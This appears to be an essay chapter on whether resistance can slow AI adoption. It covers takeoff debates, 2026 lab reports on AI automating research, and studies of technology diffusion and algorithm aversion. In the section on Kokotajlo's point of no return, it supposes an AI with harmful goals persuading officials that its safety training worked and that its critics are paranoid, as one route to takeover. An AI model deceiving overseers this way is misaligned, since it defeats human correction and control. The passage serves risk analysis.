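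Clancy objected that such arguments assume a very powerful AI, when the bottlenecks might prevent AI from becoming that powerful. This is a good reply to the scenario in which workers lose their influence, since that requires AI to have replaced most of them already. It is weaker against the argument from incentives, because a company can lobby with the profits from the first tasks it automates, long before AI has transformed the economy. That argument depends on whether the gains from each stage are large enough for companies to get the rules blocking the next stage removed.

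### What happens to groups that refuse

A country can live for a long time with rules that make it poorer if no rival takes advantage. Allan Dafoe's 2015 article *On Technological Determinism* proposes that rivals do take advantage, through a mechanism he calls military-economic adaptationism. Groups adopt different technologies, and those that become richer and stronger as a result conquer their neighbours, outgrow them or lead them to copy what works. Eventually almost every surviving group uses the decisive technology, even if most people would have preferred a world without it. Dafoe uses this to reconcile two views of history. Communities make real choices about technology in the short run, but competition narrows the possible outcomes over long periods and across the whole world.

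Competition can overcome resistance only if the technology gives its users a large advantage and rivals are close enough to exploit it. Refusers must also be unable to protect themselves in another way or to agree with their rivals that everyone will refuse. Even then, the speed depends heavily on the size of the advantage. If two countries start with equal economies, and one refuses AI and grows by 3% a year while the other adopts it and grows by 30%, the adopter's economy will be ten times as large within ten years. If a technology raises growth only from 2% to 3%, the same tenfold gap takes about 236 years to open, and voters in the slower country might never notice the cause.

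Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns is the best-known case of lasting resistance to a technology. Portuguese traders brought firearms there in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. Guns helped decide the civil wars that brought the Tokugawa family to power in 1603. The new government then restricted gunmaking to smiths it controlled, and Japanese firearms changed little for more than two centuries. Lords kept their arsenals and farmers shot at animals that raided their crops, so popular accounts exaggerate when they say that Japan gave up the gun. But the government could safely let its weapons fall behind because it faced no serious rebellion or foreign invasion after the 1630s. In 1853 the United States sent steam warships to demand access to Japanese ports. Japan's domains hurried to buy modern rifles, and the Tokugawa government fell within 15 years.

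*No True Scotland* collects other cases in which premodern societies took surprisingly different technological paths, and argues that more paths are viable than people usually assume. A case is weaker evidence against Dafoe's mechanism if the society was as sheltered from stronger rivals as Tokugawa Japan was.

No large country today is well sheltered from foreign competition, and the United States and China compete directly in AI. But international competition affects a country's total wealth and military power much more than any particular institution. French courts, for example, do not compete with Chinese courts for cases. A government could use AI throughout its army and its software industry and still keep it out of courtrooms, schools and doctors' offices. Falling far behind also does not always force a government to change. North Korea's income per person is less than a twentieth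 of South Korea's, yet its rulers, protected by nuclear weapons and Chinese support, have kept most of their economic system.

Governments could also agree to hold back together. Barnett doubted in 2023 that such an agreement would last, and compared it to the taxation of capital. Most governments would benefit from a common minimum rate, but tax havens persist because each one gains by undercutting the others. The temptation to break an agreement on AI depends partly on what governments believe. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the argument about competition back to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who reasoned in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to be the first to build superintelligent machines. It points out that belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to move first. A government that expected AI to spread slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor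 do, would have less reason to race.

### Adoption without permission

Many people already use AI without waiting for their institutions to adopt it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that people adopt AI quickly and often carelessly. The group, which forecasts rapid AI progress, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace of adoption. Before a hospital could use a tool like Epic's sepsis predictor, its managers had to hold meetings, pay the developer, hire technical staff and train the doctors, whereas a doctor can ask a chatbot about a treatment plan without any of these steps.

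The essay cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week. People also seem to forgive serious failures. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update. The company briefly took it down, and users then went back to asking it factual questions.

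The 76% figure is hard to reconcile with the 12% that Narayanan and Kapoor cite for second opinions on a diagnosis. The wording may explain much of the gap, because looking up a dose could count as help with a clinical decision. Most of these figures, like the survey of American adults, also count users rather than hours of use. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since people spend only minutes a week on Amazon and an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. This is a good argument about influence over decisions, but it is less convincing about economic growth, because AI has to do a great deal of work before it can replace much labour.

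Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their September 2025 guide by pointing to the neglected "thinking" models. Self-driving taxis, which they discussed in the original essay, are also evidence against the idea that the most aggressive adopters determine the pace of adoption. Uber and Cruise gave up their robotaxi programmes after serious accidents, while Waymo, which had a better safety record, expanded. Competition can favour careful companies when the public sees the accidents and knows whom to blame.

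A lawyer can privately ask a chatbot a question without attracting attention, so informal use can spread even where institutions are cautious. But the institution's rules stay in place, so a doctor who consults a chatbot still has to see the patient and sign the prescription. Informal use may help each doctor treat more people, but it does not let a hospital operate without doctors, which is the kind of change explosive growth would require.

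### Lobbying and persuasion

To get those changes, AI companies would have to alter the rules, and some have begun to spend heavily on politics. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million for the 2026 US midterm elections. It favoured a single national policy over a patchwork of state AI laws. They had an encouraging example in the cryptocurrency industry, whose main fund spent more than $100 million on the 2024 elections before Congress passed a law the industry wanted in July 2025. But few voters feared that cryptocurrency would take their jobs. The AI industry was also divided, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. This spending is evidence that companies badly want to influence the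 rules, but not that they can overcome a hostile public.

AI might also help overcome resistance by persuading people. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies with superintelligent systems to use them to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why persuasive ability should stop at the human level, arguing that someone who knew only their own village could not have imagined a persuader like Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan.

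*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. The researchers used 19 language models to try to change the views of nearly 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. The conversations moved opinions by an average of about 9 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move them by about 16 points, and by 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was about 40% more persuasive than a short written message. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

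These effects are large for political persuasion and are evidence that AI can change minds. They do not settle the dispute, because agreeing with a political statement is much easier than giving up a job or a professional monopoly. About 40% of the effect remained after a month, so an average shift of 9 points would shrink to less than 4. The participants had agreed to take part, whereas a nurse who fears for her job can close the chat. Trade unions and medical associations can also use the same models to argue for keeping the rules.

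### Why bad rules survive

One critic of Barnett's 2021 forecast argued that competition would force regulators to allow AI. If China restricted it and Australia did not, Australia could use AI to run mines and self-replicating factories, and might produce more than China within five to ten years. Barnett's side replied that competition does not force regulators to allow whatever is profitable, since many fields have excessive rules. Officials take the blame if something they permit goes wrong, but they don't bear the firm's lost profit if they forbid something useful.

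In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett says he can hardly name a technology that society clearly regulates too little, and he sees no strong reason to expect AI to be different. In 2023 he gave a 10% to 50% chance that open-ended legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. That is hard to reconcile with his later essay on inevitability, unless "inevitably" can mean after a long delay. The AI Futures Project regrets that past generations built too few houses in major cities and sabotaged nuclear power, which are two more examples against its own view.

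Barnett's critic replied that nuclear power never offered a tenfold saving. The same is true of housing and car dealerships. The objection therefore refutes the general claim that profitable technologies always overcome resistance, but not the narrower claim that a technology able to multiply output tenfold would do so.

The narrower claim has a different weakness, which is that no government can get the whole tenfold gain by making one decision. Officials will face thousands of separate rules, such as the requirement that a doctor sign each prescription, and repealing any one of them might raise national income by a small fraction of a percent. Foreign competition would put about as little pressure on each rule as it puts on the laws that protect car dealers, while the groups that benefit from the rule, such as doctors in the case of prescriptions, would fight hard to keep it.

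## The view that the decisive steps need no public adoption

AI companies have no equivalent of the rule that a doctor must sign each prescription. Their engineers can use an AI system to build a better one without a patient's trust or a medical regulator's approval. Some forecasters conclude that resistance will change how the economy develops but will hardly affect when AI becomes most dangerous, or when the people who control it gain the most power. On this view, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that hospitals will take decades to change, governments might have only a few years to prepare.

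### Two forecasts of world output

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about this in a long online chat in September 2021. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that advanced AI could kill everyone. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling over four years before it first doubles in one. He reasoned that any system able to transform the economy within a year would follow slightly weaker ones that were already making people a great deal of money. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of the debate, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

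Yudkowsky expected economic output to stay on its usual path until AI abruptly ended the world. He thought AI's abilities might jump once a system crossed some threshold, and that regulation would delay the use of earlier advances. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the remaining wait was "bureaucratic time rather than technology time", so an AI that designed the vaccine in an hour would hardly get it to patients any sooner. The company that built the fatal system might also be able to use the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators approved it.

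He thought most of the economy worked this way. Governments could already raise output enormously by opening their borders and letting people build more houses. They do neither, so he expected them to stop AI from building houses too. Flawless machine translation would not change immigration law. In his view, rules hold back a product that is only slightly better, and only something clever enough to get around them, as Bitcoin did, can grow very large.

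Christiano answered that AI could also improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some places would refuse to build these things, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. Yudkowsky pointed out that the whole developed world rejects open borders. Immigration policy is a poor guide to how governments would treat factories, though, because many governments compete to attract factories and few compete to attract large numbers of migrants.

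The vaccine example is also less clear than Yudkowsky made it sound. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. The company spent much of the intervening time testing whether the vaccine worked in about 30,000 volunteers. Faster design would not have shortened those tests, so Yudkowsky's conclusion holds, but bureaucracy caused only part of the delay. The delay was also far shorter than the several years vaccines usually take, because governments were frightened enough to hurry.

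Towards the end of the chat, Christiano said he had learned that Yudkowsky thought a company might come from nowhere with a model that could end the world, but did not expect one to do so with a model that earned a lot of money, because regulation and general sluggishness would prevent it. If Yudkowsky is right, slow adoption hides the danger, and a government that waits for growth to accelerate will act too late.

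### Kokotajlo's point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, reached a similar conclusion in December 2020 without assuming a sudden jump in ability. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he defines the point of no return as "the day we lose most of our ability to reduce AI risk". This would probably be a period rather than a single day and could come years before any visible disaster.

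He compares two delays. Some AI abilities will speed up world economic growth once people have had time to adopt them. Some abilities, perhaps different ones, could bring about the point of no return after a delay of their own. Suppose faster growth takes ten years of adoption and a takeover takes one year of preparation. The takeover would then come first even if the abilities it needs arrived eight years after those needed for growth. Resistance lengthens the delay before growth but may do little to the delay before a takeover, so it makes a takeover before faster growth more likely.

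Kokotajlo describes several ways AI could have decisive effects without wide public adoption. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might pay for one as an adviser and come to depend on it. Taking power might also require less construction than speeding up the economy, which requires new products, robots and factories. An AI with harmful goals might at first need only to persuade officials that its safety training had worked and that its critics were paranoid, which some respected people would probably be saying already. In another scenario, people who dismiss the risks use obedient AI to win the argument about them. Rival superpowers might also keep their best systems secret, in which case the technology's owners would themselves be preventing its wider use.

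Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European conquest. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. World output was still roughly on the path it had followed since antiquity, and its growth did not really pick up until about 1850. He concludes that non-Western societies had passed their point of no return long before the change showed in economic statistics.

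The comparison is good evidence that power can shift without rapid growth. It is weaker evidence about adoption, because European merchants, sailors and soldiers had already used ocean-going ships and guns in large numbers for generations. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, but he had many thousands of indigenous allies, and smallpox killed much of the population. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on such analogies.

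The atomic bomb is a closer parallel because the United States built it in secret during the Second World War, without customers or public debate. It changed the balance of power nine years before a nuclear reactor first supplied a public electricity grid. Resistance later stalled the construction of American reactors, but the world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing until 1986.

A powerful AI could take some actions without anyone's consent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's Mythos Preview model found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. An attacker could exploit such flaws without asking anyone, but the defenders needed organisations to install the fixes, and fixing the flaws soon took longer than finding them.

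Christiano told Kokotajlo that he still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. He thought companies would develop AI products much faster than earlier products, so they could deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. That is plausible for software that a customer can switch on, but less so where the customer needs a licence or has to rebuild a factory. Kokotajlo calls his arguments inconclusive and accepts that the point of no return could coincide with faster growth or follow it, though he wrote in a later review that the point of no return would probably come first.

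### The use with no outside adopter

AI research is less exposed to resistance than almost any other use of AI. The company that develops the system also uses it, so it has no customer to persuade. Its researchers need no licence to let a program write code or run an experiment, and a mistake usually wastes computing time without injuring anyone. Many employees own shares, so they profit from tools that take over their own tasks. The company also keeps the main benefit, a better model.

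Christiano's account of takeoff also depends on AI speeding up AI research. In the 2021 chat, he imagined that AI would at some point make the whole field move twice as fast. Research might then take six months to double in speed again, and three months to double after that. If each interval were half as long as the one before, all the doublings after the first would take a year in total, which is too little time for most hospitals or legislatures to reorganise.

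Yudkowsky asked what would happen if human gatekeepers, such as the editors of scientific journals, held the whole process to their own pace. Christiano replied that his prediction would then be wrong. He also thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and later changed their minds. AI companies have shown little sign of refusing to use AI in this way.

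### What the laboratories reported in 2026

Anthropic reports that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a tool that lets Claude edit and run programs. Adoption takes more than nine years to climb from 10% to 90% in Bass's equation with the average figures for consumer products. A share of code is not the same as a share of users, but few organisations have changed how they work so quickly.

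Claude also does some of the research itself. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program run faster. In May 2025 Claude made it about 3 times faster, and by April 2026 about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. In another project, AI agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, while the agents closed 97%. But people chose the problem and how to score the answers, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

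In September OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to a Chinese report on the company's data, 机器之心's *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026), OpenAI's research agents worked fewer total hours than its researchers until June, but by mid-August they worked 3.1 days for every human working day.

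Anthropic's figures from the same month are similar. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March, and worked with people on more than 90% of it. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

Most of these numbers measure activity, and progress has risen much less. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, criticised the company's use of an earlier staff survey, noting that people struggle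 to answer such questions accurately. In August Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

These figures can fit together because coding is only part of research. If coding took up half of a project and AI made it eight times faster, the whole project would go only about 1.8 times faster, because researchers would still have to choose problems, wait for experiments and judge the results. AI's abilities are also uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours by themselves, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

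The company's own researchers, not the public, therefore still limit the pace of AI research. METR also notes that research could accelerate a great deal before AI automates all of it. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks there is a more than 60% chance that an AI will handle all the training of its successor before 2029.

### What companies still need from other people

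Even a company that uses its best systems only internally has to pay to run them. In August the median OpenAI researcher used about $600 worth of computing a day on agents, at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is about $150,000 for the median researcher and more than $1.75 million for each of the heaviest users. Udinmwen reports that by November some researchers were using as much as $23,000 a day.

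AI laboratories' money has to come from customers or from investors who expect customers later. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that investors valued it at almost $1 trillion. Investors would be unlikely to pay that much if they expected most people to refuse the company's products. A broad refusal would therefore eventually reduce the laboratories' revenue and investment.

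But a few willing industries, such as software and finance, might provide enough money without hospitals and courts as customers. Christiano said similarly in 2021 that wide adoption doesn't have to involve many people. Google alone was already about 1% of the American economy, and he imagined that it and its peers might grow to 10% or 20%.

AI companies also need chips and electricity, and Anthropic names both as possible limits on progress. A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs land, a grid connection and usually planning permission. Local opponents can block one, but the company can then try another county or country. A national government could do more by restricting the research itself, if it could find out what was happening inside the companies.

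The developers might also hold back. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI has admitted it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and the company says that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something it should pursue. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic wants a verifiable way to pause AI development worldwide. A company that stopped alone would risk losing its lead, which is one reason to want a pause that binds everyone. On this view, the most important resistance would have to come from a few governments and the staff of a few companies, and the public could influence the outcome mainly by pressuring them.

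### What has happened since 2021

World output has kept growing by roughly 3% a year while AI has improved greatly, as Yudkowsky expected. This does not refute Christiano, who thought the four-year doubling of output would come later. Yudkowsky agreed in 2021 that 10% annual growth clearly caused by AI would look like the start of Christiano's scenario, and nothing close to that has happened.

Christiano was closer on how AI would improve. He predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and a large increase in the speed of coding well before any catastrophe. In March 2024, Claude could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later it could complete tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that, tasks that take 12 hours. This progress was very fast, but people found each version more useful than the last and paid for it.

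He also predicted enormous rises in the value of AI companies, and Anthropic's valuation supports that prediction. Yudkowsky had said that trillions of dollars of investment and revenue sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, unless AI found profits that officials could not block. But he had also said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated business such as coding assistants. Programmers did adopt AI unusually quickly, so his explanation of where AI would spread has held up better than his doubts about how much money it would attract.

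Christiano thought self-driving cars would probably be in broad use before AI became dangerous. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Yudkowsky was serious when he said AI might end the world before ordinary people could buy one. Robotaxis now carry paying passengers in a number of cities but make up a tiny share of traffic, so they have not settled the disagreement.

The order of events is now a problem for Christiano's forecast that the world economy will double over four years before it doubles in one. By August 2026 AI had made research at one leading company significantly faster, but world growth had barely changed. If AI research as a whole soon doubled in speed, then doubled again in six months and again in three, the world economy would not have four years in which to double first. Christiano could still be right if shortages of chips and electricity stretched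 those months into years, which would also give the public more time to respond.

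## Whether refusing a better technology is irrational

Using AI may change the minds of people who refuse it by mistake, but probably not of those who have good reasons, and outsiders can't easily tell the two groups apart. Economists have had the same difficulty with many earlier inventions, and in some of the best-known cases the people who seemed slow to adopt had good reasons.

### Farmers who had reasons to wait

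American seed companies began selling hybrid corn on a large scale in the early 1930s. It yielded 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn. By 1936 farmers in parts of Iowa were planting it on a tenth of their corn land, but farmers in parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that level until after 1948. To find out why, Griliches fitted an S-shaped curve to each area's figures in *Hybrid Corn* (1957), reducing each area's history to three numbers: the date adoption began, its speed, and the level at which it stopped.

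Profit explained much of the variation in all three. A hybrid bred for Iowa does badly in Alabama, so breeders had to start again in each region. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) cautions against blaming southern farmers for their slowness, because good hybrids for the South did not appear until the mid-1940s. Once the seed was on sale, it spread fastest where it paid best. The percentage gain was similar everywhere, so farmers with good land gained more corn. A gain of 15 to 20% is about 8 to 10 bushels an acre on land that yields 50, but only 3 or 4 on land that yields 20. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, adoption levelled off at 30 to 60% of the corn land, because the seed did not pay on the rest.

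Almost no farmer planted hybrids on all of his corn land the first time. Most tested the seed on a small plot, so they could find out whether the salesman was right without risking much of their crop. Farmers also need fewer harvests to notice a big improvement than a small one, which is another reason farmers on good land switched sooner.

Griliches concluded that farmers and seed companies had behaved roughly as profit-seekers would, given uncertainty and the time news takes to spread. He also predicted that other apparent exceptions would turn out to be less profitable than they looked. That prediction is hard to refute, since a researcher can always look for another hidden cost. Because his method compares areas, it would also miss any reluctance that all farmers shared. If every farmer in America had waited two years too long, the states would still have adopted in the same order.

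The tractor spread more slowly than hybrid corn. American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920, and the number didn't fall to about 3 million until 1960. Many economists thought farmers had been too slow to switch. One estimated that in 1929, for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor, there was another who should have bought one. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) tested this view with a model in which farmers can rent any machine and always choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, land and labour. With the actual prices and wages from 1910 to 1960, the farmers in the model adopted tractors at about the same pace as the real ones.

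Farmers kept horses partly because wages were low, since horses need more labour than tractors. Real farm wages hardly rose between 1910 and 1930, then halved by 1934, and doubled only in the 1940s. With wages held at their 1910 level, Manuelli and Seshadri's model predicts about 30% too few tractors by the late 1950s. Tractors also improved, and Manuelli and Seshadri estimate that their average quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. If the first tractors had been as good as those of 1960, farmers would indeed have been slow to adopt them. Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, adds that early tractors could do a much narrower range of jobs than later ones.

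The model fits closely partly because the economists chose some of its numbers to match the tractor stock in 1910 and 1960. Their result shows that sensible farmers could have adopted tractors this slowly, but some real farmers may still have been stubborn. A doctor who turned down a chatbot in 2023 may likewise have been right at the time, because the product was much worse than the one on sale in 2026.

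Many Kenyan farmers still plant traditional maize seed, although hybrids have been on sale since the 1960s and trials at research stations found that hybrids and fertiliser raised yields and profits by 40 to 100%. Suri (2009), in *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, used surveys of just over 1,200 households between 1997 and 2004. About 90% of the households had planted hybrids at some time, so ignorance can't have been the main problem. At least 30% switched into or out of hybrids during the study.

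Suri estimated how much each household would gain from hybrids before counting the cost of obtaining the seed. The average gain was about 60%, but gains varied widely. One large group had high returns and planted hybrids every time. Another gained roughly nothing and switched between hybrids and other seed. A small group would have gained the most, about 150%, but never planted them. These farmers lived a long way from anyone who sold seed and fertiliser. Seed prices were the same across the country, so dealers had little reason to open shops in remote places.

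The 150% figure is an estimate for people who never used the seed, so it depends heavily on the statistical model. Some Kenyan farmers also seem to have made mistakes. Suri reports an experiment by Duflo, Kremer and Robinson, who offered farmers fertiliser straight after the harvest, when they had money, instead of at planting time. This raised its use by 17%, about as much as halving the price would have. Those farmers apparently wanted fertiliser but didn't manage to save for it. Still, the large differences between households are a good reason not to infer a mistake from an average gain. An AI tool that saves the average lawyer five hours a week may save a particular lawyer no time.

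### Firms that left money on the table

Other studies did find firms neglecting practices that would clearly have been profitable. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues sent free consultants to randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms and compared those plants with a control group. The consultants taught ordinary factory management, such as recording defects and tracking stock. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years the firms that had received help were opening more plants.

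According to the Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a record of such trials, defects fell by about a third, stocks fell by about a sixth, and profits rose by about $325,000 a year. The consulting would have cost a paying customer around $250,000, which the added profit would have covered within ten months. The experiment included only 17 firms, but the gains were too large for hidden costs to offset easily.

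Bloom and colleagues think the main barrier was information. Owners either had not heard of the practices or did not believe they would help. Competition had not driven out the badly run firms because the better-run firms had too few managers to expand and take customers from them. Information alone was not always enough, though. The control plants received a diagnosis of their problems but no help fixing them, and they mostly did not take up the more complicated practices.

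The football makers of Sialkot, Pakistan, looked at first like another case of ignorance. About 135 firms there produce some 30 million balls a year, including some for the biggest brands. A standard ball has 20 hexagonal panels and 12 pentagonal ones, which workers cut from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues invented a die that fits more pentagons on each sheet (*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, 2017). It reduced total costs by about 1%, a worthwhile saving in an industry with profit margins of 8%.

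In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 firms, gave its value in cash ($300) to 18 others, and gave nothing to 79. They expected the 35 to start using it quickly and planned to study how it spread to the rest. Fifteen months later, only 5 of the 35 had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. One firm that had received nothing had bought 40 dies.

That firm paid its workers a monthly salary with a bonus. More than 90% of the others paid by the piece. The new die slowed cutters down, at least while they were learning, so cutters paid by the piece would earn less while the owner kept the savings on leather. So they told their bosses the die was no good.

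To test this explanation, the researchers ran a second experiment in September 2013 with the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business. At 15 of the firms, they offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, each about a month's earnings, for showing the owner that they could use the die properly. The other 16 firms got only a reminder of the die's benefits and the offer of another demonstration. In each group, 13 firms had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, 5 of the 13 in the payment group had adopted it, compared with none in the reminder group. The typical firm stood to save $413 a month, so it could have made such payments itself and recovered the money in about three weeks.

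The numbers are small, but Atkin and colleagues found that the effect was statistically significant under tests designed for small samples. The cutters were protecting their pay, and their only mistake was thinking that the die might permanently slow them down a lot. The owners misjudged the die because the people who understood it had a reason to mislead them. A survey of the owners alone would have found that they sincerely believed the technology did not work. Staff reports that an AI tool is useless may need to be treated with suspicion for the same reason in firms that pay by the hour or by the piece, and where the tool might lead to job losses.

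### Preferring things as they are

Psychologists have looked for mistakes that do not depend on anyone's pay. In 1988 the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser published experiments on what they called status quo bias. In one, students imagined inheriting money from a great-uncle and chose among four investments, including government bonds and shares in a risky company. Some inherited cash. Others learned that the uncle had already put much of the money into one of the four investments, and that moving it would cost almost nothing. Students chose an investment more often when they had inherited it.

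A survey of Californian electricity customers, published in 1991, found a similar pattern among people with real experience of the alternatives. About 60% of customers with a reliable supply preferred their present service, and under 6% wanted the less reliable service at a 30% discount. Among customers with frequent power cuts, 58% also preferred what they had, and under 6% would pay 30% more for the reliable supply.

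Samuelson and Zeckhauser thought that preferring the status quo could be rational. Switching takes effort, and a familiar option is less uncertain than a new one. Customers used to power cuts, for example, may have already bought candles and generators. The preference is harder to defend when it arises because people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, or regret a bad outcome more if they caused it by acting. ChatGPT users' neglect of the "thinking" models looks like this sort of inertia, since it largely ended when OpenAI made the switch for them.

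The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Their example is treatments that might make people more intelligent, which many people think would do more harm than good. Bostrom and Ord ask such people whether it would be good to make everyone slightly less intelligent. If they reject that too, they must think that the present level is about the best possible, which would be a remarkable coincidence. If they cannot explain why it is the best, status quo bias is the likely reason for their view.

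Suppose a hospital's doctors oppose letting software read more of its scans. To apply the test, we ask whether they would like software to do less than it does now, perhaps by removing the programs that already interpret heart tracings. If they want neither change, the test only shifts to them the burden of explaining why the present division of work is right. Often they have a good explanation. The new programs lack the old ones' long record, and retraining the staff would take months.

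Bostrom and Ord designed a second version to remove the burden of change from the comparison. In it, a chemical in the water is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a treatment can cancel the effect. Most people would accept the treatment. Later the chemical disappears, and because the treatment still works, everyone is about to become cleverer than before. Someone who would not reverse the treatment at that point cannot think that higher intelligence is bad in itself.

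For AI, one might imagine that half of a region's radiologists retire and hospitals use software to keep up. Years later, enough new radiologists arrive to replace them. If patients would rather keep the software as well and have shorter waits, their original objection was probably not to software reading scans. But they might also prefer this out of inertia, since keeping the software would by then require no action.

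Both versions work best when the change is a small increase or decrease in some quantity. They are much less useful for a decision to build a system that might escape its makers' control, because there is no equal and opposite decision to compare it with. They also can't separate bias from self-interest. A radiologist who would lose income with more automation, and whose hospital would struggle with less, has a good personal reason to prefer the current level.

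### Misjudging the machine

People may also have a specific prejudice against algorithms. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published five experiments on what they called algorithm aversion. In some of these, participants and a statistical model each used details from business school applications to predict how well students had done. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's accuracy or on a person's. Those who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. In later experiments, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its answers slightly.

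Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite in 2019. Their participants estimated quantities such as a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and could then revise the estimate. When they believed the advice came from an algorithm, they moved about 45% of the way towards it, compared with 30% when they believed the same advice came from other people. National security experts, however, discounted the algorithm's advice and made worse forecasts as a result.

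The two results are compatible. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and most were comparing it with other people's judgement rather than their own. In 2025 Xin Qin and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 163 studies, with about 82,000 responses to 93 kinds of decision. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than a human and that the decision did not require attention to them as individuals. Otherwise they preferred humans. Both conditions tend to hold for detecting fraud, but not for therapy or job interviews.

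If that is right, better AI should reduce the part of the aversion that comes from doubts about its ability. The wish for individual attention may last longer, and it is not always a mistake. A patient who wants a human therapist may value being understood by another person. Most of these studies asked about brief or imaginary encounters with AI, so they are weak evidence about what people will do after using it every day for years.

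A more specific error is misjudging which tasks AI can do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, gave ChatGPT 414 questions from an international school mathematics test. It answered 82% correctly, against 67% for a sample of people, and was no less accurate on the questions people found hard. A separate group of 911 people then predicted its results. Their average prediction of 80% was very close to its actual score. But they assumed that questions hard for people would also be hard for ChatGPT, so they overestimated its accuracy on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones. Their predictions for individual questions were almost unrelated to its actual results.

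Failing an easy question is a sign of low ability in a person, so people who see AI make a silly mistake conclude that it can't do anything difficult. Dreyfuss and Raux modeled a firm that reasons this way. It adopts AI too late and then, because of the same misunderstanding, uses it too widely, including for tasks that people still do better. They don't insist that this reasoning is foolish, since experience with humans is a natural place to start. Their experiment used an early version of ChatGPT and covered only mathematics, so the size of the error may have changed since.

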